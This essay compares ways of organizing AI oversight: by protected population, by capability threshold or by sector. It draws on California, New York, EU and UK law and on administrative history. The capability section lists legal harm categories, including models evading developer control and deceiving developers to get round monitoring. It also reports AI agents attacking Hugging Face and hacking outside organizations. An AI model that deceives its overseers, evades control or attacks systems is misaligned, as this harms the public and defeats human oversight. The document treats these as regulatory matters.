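# Organizing AI Oversight Around Protected Populations, Capabilities or Sectors

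## What are the three ways to organize AI oversight?

AI oversight consists of the rules governments set for companies that build and supply artificial intelligence, and the agencies that enforce those rules. Legislators have mostly organized the rules in three ways. Population-based oversight gives extra protection to a group of users, most often children. Capability-based oversight regulates an AI model according to what it can do, or according to a measurable proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it. Sector-based oversight leaves AI in each field, such as medicine or banking, to the regulator that already supervises that field. Each approach covers some users and harms and misses others.

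### One chatbot, three users

Suppose three people in California talk to the same chatbot every night. One is a lonely 14-year-old. Another is a 40-year-old man who has lost his job and begun to write about suicide. The third is a 78-year-old widow who lives alone. The chatbot is a general-purpose product that other people use for homework, recipes and tax questions, and nobody sold it to them as a friend or a therapist.

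Although the case is invented, its details are ordinary. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), a survey release from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that two thirds of adults also use chatbots, and that both children and adults use them for companionship. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an ethics paper on chatbots that use the language of care, discusses similar users: a 14-year-old contrasted with a 40-year-old, and a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse.

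A rule built around children applies according to the user's age. The 14-year-old is under 18, so the company must provide extra protection, perhaps a daily time limit or a ban on simulated romance. The rule does not protect the 40-year-old man, who is probably in the most immediate danger of the three. It does not protect the widow either, unless legislators write another rule for older people.

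Whether a rule built around capability applies depends on how much computation the developer used to train the model, and often on how large the developer is, not on anything about the three users. If the model passes the threshold, the developer has the same duties whether its users are children or engineers. Those duties also tend to concern harm on a much larger scale than a single suicide. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, for instance, deals with incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property.

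Under a sector rule, the question is whether these conversations are medicine. In the United States, the answer depends largely on intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers the product. This chatbot has no particular purpose, though that is open to dispute. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that chatbots regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that many developers choose labels such as "wellness" to avoid the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center argues in *AI in Medicine* (2026) that a manufacturer's own claims about intended use are not enough to escape FDA regulation. It makes this argument about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and marketed as neither a diagnostic nor a symptom-screening tool.

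One Californian rule probably does cover the man of 40. Since January 2026 the state has required operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for users of every age. The state defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect that definition to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions. A protection that applies to every user, regardless of group, is a universal safeguard.

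### Trigger, duty and enforcer

Each of these rules has three parts. The trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply, the duty is what the company must then do, and the enforcer is the body that can investigate, fine or sue.

Population-based oversight applies when a user belongs to a protected population, a group to which the law gives extra protection because its members are thought to be at higher risk. It requires added safeguards for that group and, in most cases, finding out who belongs to it. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires chatbot operators either to determine each user's age or to treat every user as a child. Most of its duties begin in July 2027, and public prosecutors enforce it.

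Capability-based oversight applies when a model or its developer passes a threshold of ability, or of a stand-in for ability. It usually requires developers to assess the model for severe risks, publish the results and report incidents. Models near the limit of current ability are called frontier models, and laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training. California's frontier AI act, for example, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties.

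Sector-based oversight regulates AI according to the field in which it is used. The field's existing requirements for products and professionals apply, and its own regulator enforces them. Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for example, the FDA regulates software that meets the statutory definition of a medical device.

Writers on AI policy often use different categories. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare rules for models, rules for uses, and rules for the large companies at the frontier. They favour the last, with a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research. Model and company triggers both belong to capability-based oversight as defined above, because a developer's spending, like its training computation, is a proxy for how powerful its models are. Rules on uses overlap with sector-based oversight, though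 some uses, such as hiring, occur in every industry. *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* argues that legislators should define a law's scope by the risks they want to reduce and avoid the term "artificial intelligence" altogether. It traces those risks to technical approaches, applications and capabilities. Neither scheme has a category for the person using the system. That is understandable in a debate about cyberattacks and weapons, which can hurt anyone, but it fits the three Californians less well, since the same reply might comfort one of them and harm another.

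### The enforcer is a separate choice

Legislators can pass a law for children without creating an agency for children, or create the agency without the law, though people often confuse the two proposals. The first concerns what triggers oversight, and the second concerns how the enforcer is designed.

In Britain, for example, the communications regulator Ofcom is enforcing a child-protection rule, in one case against an AI company. Ofcom's responsibilities as a sector regulator include telephones, broadband, post, the radio spectrum and broadcasting, and Parliament also gave it the job of enforcing the Online Safety Act. The Act requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out. In January 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation under that rule into Novi Ltd, which runs an AI character companion chatbot. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a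 pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, and a further £30,000 for ignoring a request for information.

New York's approach to frontier models is equally mixed. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The Act's trigger has nothing to do with finance, but according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act gives rulemaking power to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The same office will oversee enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

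| Law | Trigger | Enforcer | Field of the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 | A companion chatbot's user is under 18 | Attorney General and other public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents can also sue | General law enforcement |
| California's frontier AI act | Training computation, with revenue for the heavier duties | Attorney General | General law enforcement |
| New York RAISE Act | Development of a frontier model | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Finance |
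| UK Online Safety Act, age-check rule | A service allows pornography that children could reach | Ofcom | Communications |
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A product meets the definition of a medical device | FDA | Food and medical products |

California assigns both of its laws to the Attorney General, although their triggers are quite different. California and New York use similar triggers in their frontier model laws but assign those laws to different kinds of office. None of the five laws relies on an agency organized around a group of people.

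Distinguishing the trigger from the enforcer helps identify why a law isn't working. If a child-safety law does not reduce harm, the trigger may be at fault because companies cannot tell which users are children, or the enforcer may have too few staff or know too little about chatbots. Better age checks would solve only the first problem.

### Hybrids and risk-based regulation

Most laws have more than one trigger. SB 1119, as enacted (CalMatters, 2026), depends mainly on the user's age, but the product's capabilities, the company's size and the sector also matter. The audit requirement does not apply to companies with revenue under $500 million until 2032, and the ban on diagnosing or treating a child has an exception for chatbots that the FDA regulates as medical devices.

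The UK act combines protections for children with a test of the type of service. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, it covers services on which users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. Many standalone chatbots are none of these and fall outside the act, as RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) noted in March. If the 14-year-old lived in Leeds, the act's protection might depend on whether the chatbot could search the web.

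"Risk-based" regulation can look like a fourth approach. It is better understood as a way of setting duties, which any of the three approaches can use. The law professor Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), uses "risk regulation" for laws that try to assess and reduce possible harms, largely before they happen, where a liability system would compensate people afterwards. She finds at least four versions of it:

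- the heavily quantitative risk assessment that US agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s;
- impact assessment as a form of democratic oversight, on the model of US environmental law;
- a British version, in which regulators allocate their staff and enforcement according to the size of the risk;
- risk management inside companies, which the US standards institute NIST supports with voluntary guidance.

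All four leave open what puts a chatbot into a high or low tier of risk. The EU's AI Act, whose draft Kaminski describes as resting on existing product-safety regulation, assigns tiers mostly by field of use. (The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" in the National Law Review, July 2026.) A proposal in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) would assign tiers by population. It would replace the single cut-off between child and adult with classes of developmental risk, and would treat AI aimed at older or impaired people as high-risk by default. A chatbot built for widows would then fall into the high tier, but it is less clear whether an all-purpose chatbot that a widow happens to use would too.

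Kaminski also warns that risk regulation generally assumes a technology will go into use and then tries to fix it, and that it works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify. Dependence on a chatbot and slow withdrawal from other people are both hard to quantify.

### Vulnerability, age assurance and general-purpose models

Vulnerability is a raised chance of suffering harm or exploitation, whether from a lasting trait or a passing situation. Xu and colleagues, following the philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, separate three sources of it. Inherent vulnerability is part of the human condition, since everyone can fall ill and everyone depends on care at some time. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as a widow's bereavement or a 40-year-old man's lost job. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from an attempted remedy, as when a chatbot designed to comfort a lonely person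 deepens that person's dependence on it. A protective law might do the same if it cut a teenager off from their only support. Vulnerability is a matter of degree and changes over time, whereas membership of a protected population is a yes-or-no legal status. The 40-year-old who lost his job is vulnerable but belongs to no population that an age rule would protect.

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range, such as asking for a birth date, checking a document or estimating age from a photograph of the face. Some methods are much stronger than others. California's Attorney General has proposed regulations that would accept facial analysis and government identification but not a user's own declaration. Eichen and Leong expect these regulations to set the standard for chatbots that people reach through a web browser. A company needs age assurance to comply with any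 rule triggered by age, unless it treats everyone as a child. Capability-based rules don't require it, because a developer can measure its own training runs without knowing anything about its users.

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, so it can be used in any sector. The close equivalent in California's frontier act is a "foundation model", which is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Such models are especially hard to oversee by sector because no single industry's regulator is the obvious choice to regulate them.

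### Four tests

There are four tests for comparing the approaches. One is coverage, meaning which users and harms a rule reaches. In the California case, an age rule reaches one of three users, while the universal suicide protocol reaches all three but addresses only one kind of harm.

The test of a rule's results is whether people suffer less harm after it takes effect. Compliance is weaker evidence. Ofcom's £730,000 in fines shows that it is enforcing its age-check rule, and perhaps that more sites will check ages, but the fines alone are not evidence that children are better off.

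Coordination matters because several agencies may each be responsible for part of the same product. A chatbot that gives a teenager medical advice could concern both the FDA and the Attorney General, and each might reasonably leave it to the other.

The last test is speed, the time between the first signs of a new harm and the first official response. Agencies can be slow for legal reasons as well as from inattention. In August 2026, when people were already using ordinary chatbots for mental health support, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

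## Why have governments rarely built agencies around groups of people?

California gave the job of enforcing SB 1119 to public prosecutors rather than to a new department for children, and few legislatures would have done otherwise. Most governments divide their work by service, so one department runs schools, another runs hospitals, and both deal with children. A British committee gave the classic defence of this arrangement in 1918. The debate it began is about who should enforce a law, not what should trigger it.

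### The Haldane committee's argument

In July 1917 the British government appointed the Machinery of Government Committee to advise on how to divide its functions. Lord Haldane, a former Lord Chancellor, chaired it, and the social reformer Beatrice Webb was a member. *The State Machine*, a New Zealand newspaper article from April 1919 available on Papers Past, reprints long extracts from the committee's report.

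The committee complained that departments had grown up piecemeal and now overlapped. It considered making each minister responsible for a class of people, which might produce a Ministry for Paupers, a Ministry for Children or a Ministry for the Unemployed. The alternative was to make each minister responsible for a service, so that a Ministry of Education would teach whoever needed teaching and deal with people only as learners. The committee recommended dividing the work by service because it thought that dividing it by class of people tended towards "Lilliputian administration", meaning a set of miniature governments that each do a little of everything.

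The argument has four premises:

- Persons and services are the only two bases for dividing the work.
- A department does a service better when it concentrates on that service than when it provides everything for one class of people.
- A department for one class serves a sectional interest, while a department for a service looks to the whole community.
- Division by service causes the least confusion and overlap.

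The claim that agencies can be organized on only two bases is the easiest to reject, because later writers counted at least four and "service" can mean either a goal, such as health, or a skill, such as medicine.

The claim about quality matters most, because the charge of Lilliputian administration depends on it. A Ministry for Children would need its own doctors, teachers and inspectors, and might have too few of each to do any job well. The American political scientist Herbert Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, objected that the committee had assumed this without explaining why a child health unit would do worse work in a department of child welfare than in a department of health. With the same staff and budget, the unit's place on the organization chart might make little difference. The premise is more convincing for a small agency that can afford only a few specialists.

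A department for children probably would advocate for children, as the committee feared. Whether that is a fault depends on how well the group is represented without one. Children have no vote and no trade union, so a minister who argues their case may only be correcting a bias against them.

The committee itself qualified the claim about overlap, conceding that no division between departments could be watertight. A sick child at school, for example, would still concern both Education and Health. The committee expected other ministries to keep their own branches for educational or health work, and thought some would need standing joint bodies to stay in touch.

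Even so, the recommendation lasted. In 2007, the House of Commons Public Administration Committee's *Machinery of Government Changes* still described the structure of British government as fundamentally the product of Haldane's report. Britain came close to a Ministry for Children that year, when it created the Department for Children, Schools and Families. The next government turned it back into a Department for Education in 2010.

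### Gulick's four bases of organization

Luther Gulick, an American expert on public administration, observed in his 1937 essay *Notes on the Theory of Organization* that every public employee works towards some purpose, uses some process, deals with some persons or things, and works in some place. A government can group its staff by any of these, and each choice has drawbacks.

| Basis | Who works together | Gains | Costs |
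|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Everyone pursuing one goal, such as education | One director controls the whole job, and the public can judge the result | Goals overlap; a department may have too little technical work to keep good specialists |
| Process | Everyone with one skill, such as engineering | Skills stay current, and specialists have a career to follow | Specialists may care more for technique than for the result |
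| Clientele | Everyone serving one group, such as veterans | The group has one office to deal with, whose staff know it well | Staff must do many unlike jobs; people belong to several groups; lobbies gain influence |
| Place | Everyone working in one area | Services fit local needs | National policy becomes uneven, and managers may take a narrow view |

In Gulick's terms, population-based agencies are clientele departments, and sector regulators are mostly purpose departments. An office of engineers who test frontier models would be closest to a process department, though the match is loose.

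Two of Gulick's objections to clientele departments go beyond Haldane's. First, groups overlap. The widow in the earlier example is old, bereaved and possibly a patient, so three such departments could claim her, or each could leave her to the others. Second, Gulick thought an agency for a group usually comes to depend on that group's lobby and speaks for it even against the general interest.

The experience of American veterans supports his point about the politics. Congress created the first Hoover Commission in 1947 to make the executive branch more efficient, and the commission proposed reforms to veterans' affairs. *Veterans as a Social Movement* describes how the American Legion, the largest veterans' organization, defeated all of them with help from the head of the Veterans Administration. An efficiency expert would see this as a failure of democratic control, but a veteran would see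 the agency and its allies doing their job.

### Simon's objection

Simon thought the usual principles of administration resembled proverbs, because each had an equally plausible opposite. He argued that the four bases for organizing departments conflict, since a department organized on one basis gives up much of what the other three offer. He also found them ambiguous, because the same office can fit several of them.

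He illustrated the conflict with two recommendations a consultant might make about school health. One was that the school board should hand this work to the health department, because the department lacks control over the health of schoolchildren. The other was that the health department should hand its work with schoolchildren to the school board, because the board looks after them for most of the time they are away from home but has almost no control over their health. Each recommendation follows from a respectable principle, and nothing in the theory favours either.

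The ambiguity of these categories was more damaging. An education department has both a purpose (education) and a clientele (children). The forest service has a purpose (conserving forests), a process (managing them), a clientele (the lumbermen and cattlemen who use them) and a place (publicly owned forest land). Simon's strongest example was a unit providing medical care for school-age children in Multnomah County, Oregon. It would be a place unit inside a body that did the same work for the whole state, a clientele unit inside one that served children of all ages, and a purpose or process unit, with no way to say which, inside an education department. He concluded that the labels describe an office only in relation to the larger body it belongs to. New York's frontier-model office, for instance, is a specialist technical unit within a finance regulator, and moving it to a consumer protection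 agency would change its label but not its work.

Simon also mocked the idea that moving an office changes what it does. A British writer had argued that a Ministry of Education would teach outdated farming by modern methods, while a Ministry of Agriculture would teach modern farming by outdated methods. Simon called this a "rather mystical faith in the potency of bureau-shuffling".

Georgiou argues in *A Blast at the Past* (2013) that Simon's famous critique was unfair to Gulick because it refuted a claim he never made. Georgiou counts fourteen advantages and sixteen disadvantages in Gulick's discussion of the four bases, and points out that Gulick expressly denied there was one most effective system. Georgiou has a point, but Gulick attached no weights to these thirty considerations, so a legislator could still use them to justify any choice. Simon proposed keeping the bases as criteria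 for describing an organization and doing research to find out how much each one matters. Neither he nor Gulick had that research, so actual agencies are a better guide.

### The US Children's Bureau

*Children's Bureau* (Lindenmeyer, 2011) traces the idea for the US Children's Bureau to a breakfast in 1903, when Lillian Wald complained to her fellow reformer Florence Kelley that the government spent money on crops and farm animals but ignored children. President Taft signed the founding act on 9 April 1912, making the United States the first country with a national agency devoted solely to children. The act told the Bureau to investigate and report on "the welfare of children and child life among all classes" (Social Security Administration, *The Children's Bureau*). Its first appropriation was $25,640.

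The Bureau had a staff of fifteen and no services to run, and it began by studying why so many babies died. Its first study, in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in 1913, used four staff, $2,500 and volunteers from women's clubs, according to a Children's Bureau timeline. The Bureau put the national infant death rate at 132 per 1,000 births, compared with 83 in New Zealand and 94 in Norway. Its investigators blamed poor sanitation, poor medical care and poverty. This is the best evidence for a population agency. Because its subject was the child, the Bureau had reason to study all of these causes, while a health department had reason to study the medical care and a public works department the sewers.

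An agency created for one group can still have a narrow idea of who belongs to it. The Children's Bureau did not study all children equally well, and the encyclopedia entry *Children's Bureau* criticizes it for neglecting children from non-traditional households, including those whose mothers worked. Lindenmeyer notes that its first chief, Julia Lathrop, promoted the ideal of a family with a father who earned the living and a mother who stayed at home.

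The Bureau then began to run programmes, each in a field where another agency also worked. In 1921 Congress gave it charge of grants to the states for the health of mothers and infants. The American Medical Association attacked the programme as socialized medicine, and the Public Health Service wanted control of the work. The Bureau had two staff physicians, too few to satisfy the doctors, which was the kind of problem Haldane's committee had warned about. Funding ended in 1929, by which time infant mortality had dropped to 67.9 per 1,000. The grants can't explain all of that decline, because the rate had already fallen by 24 per cent between 1915 and 1921.

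The Social Security Act of 1935 gave the Children's Bureau three more grant programmes, for maternal and child health, disabled children and child welfare. But Congress assigned Aid to Dependent Children, which also fitted the Bureau's mission, to the Social Security Board, according to the Social Security Administration. From 1938 the Bureau also enforced the federal limits on child labour.

President Truman broke up most of this arrangement in 1946. The law he acted under allowed a president to regroup agencies "according to major purposes", which is close to Haldane's principle. In his message to Congress (Truman, 1946, *President Truman's Federal Reorganization of 1946*), he objected to duplication and did not accuse the Bureau of bad work. State health departments drew money from both the Public Health Service and the Bureau, state welfare departments drew it from both the Bureau and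 the Bureau of Public Assistance, and each source set its own standards.

The U.S. Government's *Reorganization Plan No. 2 of 1946* (1946) took effect that July and divided the Bureau's functions as follows:

- Child labour enforcement stayed in the Department of Labor, because its Wage and Hour Division enforced the rest of the same act.
- The grant programmes went, with the Bureau itself, to the Federal Security Agency, a forerunner of today's health department. The agency's head could assign them to any of its officials.
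- Investigating and reporting on child life, the original task of 1912, was the only function that the plan guaranteed to the Bureau.

Truman expected the children's programmes to gain from closer contact with health and education staff. Lindenmeyer writes that the change prepared the way for the Children's Bureau to lose all its administrative and regulatory duties. The Bureau now works mainly on child abuse, foster care and adoption. In its centenary history, it attributes the outcome partly to success, writing that the mandate to cover the whole child "grew too large for a single government agency".

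The children's programmes continued without the agency. Child labour rules still applied according to a worker's age, and labour inspectors enforced them. But no single office had the authority to run children's health, welfare and labour programmes together any longer.

### Australia's eSafety office

Australia, by contrast, set up a Children's eSafety Commissioner in July 2015 under the Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act. The Commissioner's main new task was to handle complaints about serious cyberbullying of children and get social media companies to remove the material. The office also took over an older scheme for complaints about illegal online content, which had never been limited to children.

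Within two years the office was doing a good deal of work for adults. It offered training and advice on the online abuse of women, and the government wanted it to take reports of intimate images shared without consent, which harms adults as well as teenagers. In June 2017 Parliament removed "Children's" from the Commissioner's title and extended the office's general functions to all Australians. The government said people of any age should be able to tell where to go for help.

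The legal powers came later. Parliament added penalties for sharing intimate images in 2018, and the Online Safety Act 2021, in force since January 2022, introduced a complaints scheme for adults who suffer serious online abuse. Adults' complaints must meet a higher standard than children's, including evidence that the abuser probably intended serious harm. The office also enforces Australia's minimum age for social media accounts. The agency now serves everyone, but several of its rules still depend on age.

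The change would not have surprised Simon, because the office for children's online safety had always been an office for online safety too. Its staff had learned how to assess abusive posts and persuade companies to remove them, and those skills work just as well when the victim is an adult.

### Why one agency shrank and the other grew

Political support is one possible reason for the difference. The Children's Bureau was popular, and women's clubs had done much of its early fieldwork, but when Truman reorganized the government it had no lobby as strong as the American Legion. Political support can't be the whole explanation, though, because no mass organization of bullied children pushed for the eSafety office.

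Competition for the work probably matters more. Almost every programme the Bureau ran could plausibly have gone to another agency. Doctors could claim the maternity grants, labour inspectors the factory rules and welfare officials the payments, and each could argue that specialists would do the job better. The eSafety office had fewer rivals because hardly any Australian agency was already handling individual complaints about abusive posts, so it could add new groups of users without taking work from a stronger department.

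If that is right, a children's agency for AI would be in its weakest position where it duplicated an existing regulator, for example by reviewing medical chatbots for teenagers alongside the FDA. It would be in a stronger position when it investigated what happens to children across all the products they use and argued publicly for changes. Two agencies are little evidence for a general rule, but the 1946 plan fits it, because investigation was the only function that Truman did not offer to anyone else.

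## How does oversight by capability work, and whom does it protect?

Capability-based oversight begins with an AI model, sometimes before the model exists, whereas the Children's Bureau and Australia's eSafety office began with a group of people. The main examples are California's SB 53 (the bill that became the state's frontier AI act), New York's RAISE Act, and the part of the EU AI Act that deals with general-purpose models. That part regulates models "according to their capabilities" (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025), while the rest of the EU act sorts AI systems by risk.

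### From threshold to penalty

Oversight by capability starts with a count of the operations used to train a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and California's act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under Article 51 of the EU's *AI Act*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of what it can do.

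Both states count the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as in the original training run. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, which would make the model a frontier model even though the original run alone would not have.

A large developer must then work out whether its model could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither state prescribes any tests, so the developer picks its own, decides which results would be alarming, and describes its approach in a "frontier AI framework" that it must publish, review every year and follow. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of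 any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services or, in New York, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both states also let members of the public report incidents. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the fines apply only to large developers.

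The EU requires developers of AI models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, test them by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
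| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations (presumption) |
| Heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | No company-size test |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the act |
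| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU penalty is the only one likely to trouble a large company. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be €300 million. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining those powers, and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

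### Which harms count?

The two state laws cover the same fixed list of harms. Their definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what a developer must assess and plan for, and their definition of "critical safety incident" determines what the developer must report.

| What the model does, or what happens to it | Smallest harm that counts |
|---|---|
| Gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
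| Carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight | The same |
| Evades the control of its developer or user | The same |
| Causes injury after its developer loses control of it | One death or bodily injury |
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that encode what it learned) | One death or bodily injury |
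| Deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | No injury needed, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The first three rows list the catastrophic risks, and any harm from one of them is also a critical safety incident. New York first set its casualty figure at 100 people, then lowered it to match California's when it amended the act in March 2026.

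If the chatbot encouraged the 40-year-old man to kill himself and he died, probably neither law would require a report. He is one person, and the threshold is 51. Encouraging suicide isn't on the list of conduct, although it is a crime in California when a human does it. The developer also wouldn't have lost control of the model in the ordinary sense, because the model was answering messages as usual. A lawyer could argue that a model that failed to follow its developer's suicide safeguards had escaped control. Neither legislature defined loss of control, so a court might agree, and one death would then be enough. The same difficulty would arise if a patient died after following a chatbot's bad medical advice.

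Slow harms are even less likely to be covered. The 14-year-old who gradually stops seeing friends, for example, has suffered no bodily injury. If a chatbot harmed 60 children in 60 separate conversations, the harm would count only if a court treated them all as a single incident and the chatbot's conduct was on the list.

The EU rules are more open because they set no casualty figure and define systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Widespread dependence on chatbots among teenagers could arguably qualify. One person's case would not be a systemic risk, but it might be a reportable incident. The act's definition of a serious incident, written for AI systems rather than models, includes a person's death or serious harm to their health. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers, published in July 2025, uses similar terms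 and includes mental harm. So a slow harm to one child could be reportable in Europe once it became serious, if the developer learned of it and accepted that its model had contributed.

Even a dramatic event can fall outside the state definitions. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Cyberattacks are on California's list, but if this one injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars' damage, it would be a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The complaint's title page cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

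The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who steered the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

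### The case for a capability trigger

The best argument for this approach is that its rules can apply before a product exists. A developer can estimate its training computation before training starts, so it knows early whether the rules will apply. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun training a frontier model. By contrast, age rules and medical device rules mostly apply once there is a product and someone to use it.

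These laws impose duties early, but they do not let officials in either state block a model because it is dangerous. New York's original act banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required a yearly independent audit. The law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the 2026 amendments removed both. Officials in either state can now fine a large developer for hiding a risk or breaking its own framework, but a developer that promises little in its framework has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

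The second advantage is that one set of duties covers everything people later do with the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive or blackmail users would arise in training, and users could not detect or fix it. Rules on uses also require legislators to predict those uses, and can burden harmless ones. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs and services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

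Because oversight by capability doesn't require the developer to check ages, it gives a widow who would never call herself vulnerable the same protection as a child. It also protects people who have never used a chatbot, which matters if the danger is an engineered virus. An age rule could not match this protection against the harms on the list.

### Is training computation a good measure?

Computation is used as a proxy for ability, and ability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that rules based on a proxy for another proxy can drift from their purpose. It also notes that computation is easy to measure and verify, and is a better indicator of performance than parameter count or dataset size.

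Training computation has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities since legislators first chose these thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a question before answering. It performed better when given more computing time to answer, and that time does not count as training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

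Training computation is also hard to count. It is unclear whether a developer should include the computation it used to generate artificial training data or to run an experiment that failed, or whether a model inherits the status of an earlier model that discovered a better design for it. Two states could set the same threshold and answer these questions differently. Companies might also adjust their accounts to stay just under a threshold, although *Legal Considerations* describes training computation as difficult to manipulate.

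A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold itself, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature, with its first report due by January 2027.

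California considered regulating AI models directly by their ability. An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Legislators later dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using dangerous ability as a trigger because it would reward developers for not testing their models. For example, a company that never tested its model for deception would never find the ability that brought it under the law.

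Cheap models remain the largest gap for ordinary users, because a less capable model that may be little help in building a weapon can still keep a lonely person talking all night. New York's original act covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, but the amendments removed them. A company that runs a companion app on a small model can therefore fall outside both state laws, even if its users are mostly teenagers.

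### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law for their company trigger would cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They offer the figure as an illustration.

Supporters of regulating frontier AI companies rather than individual models argue that the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. Their main reason is that some dangers don't come from any single model. An employee could sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government could steal a valuable training method. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one, although none of them would pass a threshold alone. Supporters compare AI developers with banks. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more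 dangerous because its maker is badly run, but a bank's failings can suddenly make a safe product risky, so American law regulates many financial companies as companies.

I find the argument about dangers outside the model the more convincing of the two.

The states have already adopted part of the idea, since their heavier duties depend on a company's revenue. New York's original act came closer to the proposal because it defined a large developer by its spending on computation. Revenue is a weaker test than spending, because a new laboratory with billions from investors and few customers could train a frontier model and still avoid the heavier duties.

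However, a company trigger would do little for the three Californians, because a high spending threshold is meant to leave out small firms, including the maker of a cheap companion app. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this because their proposal concerns frontier risks, and they don't offer it as the only way to regulate AI.

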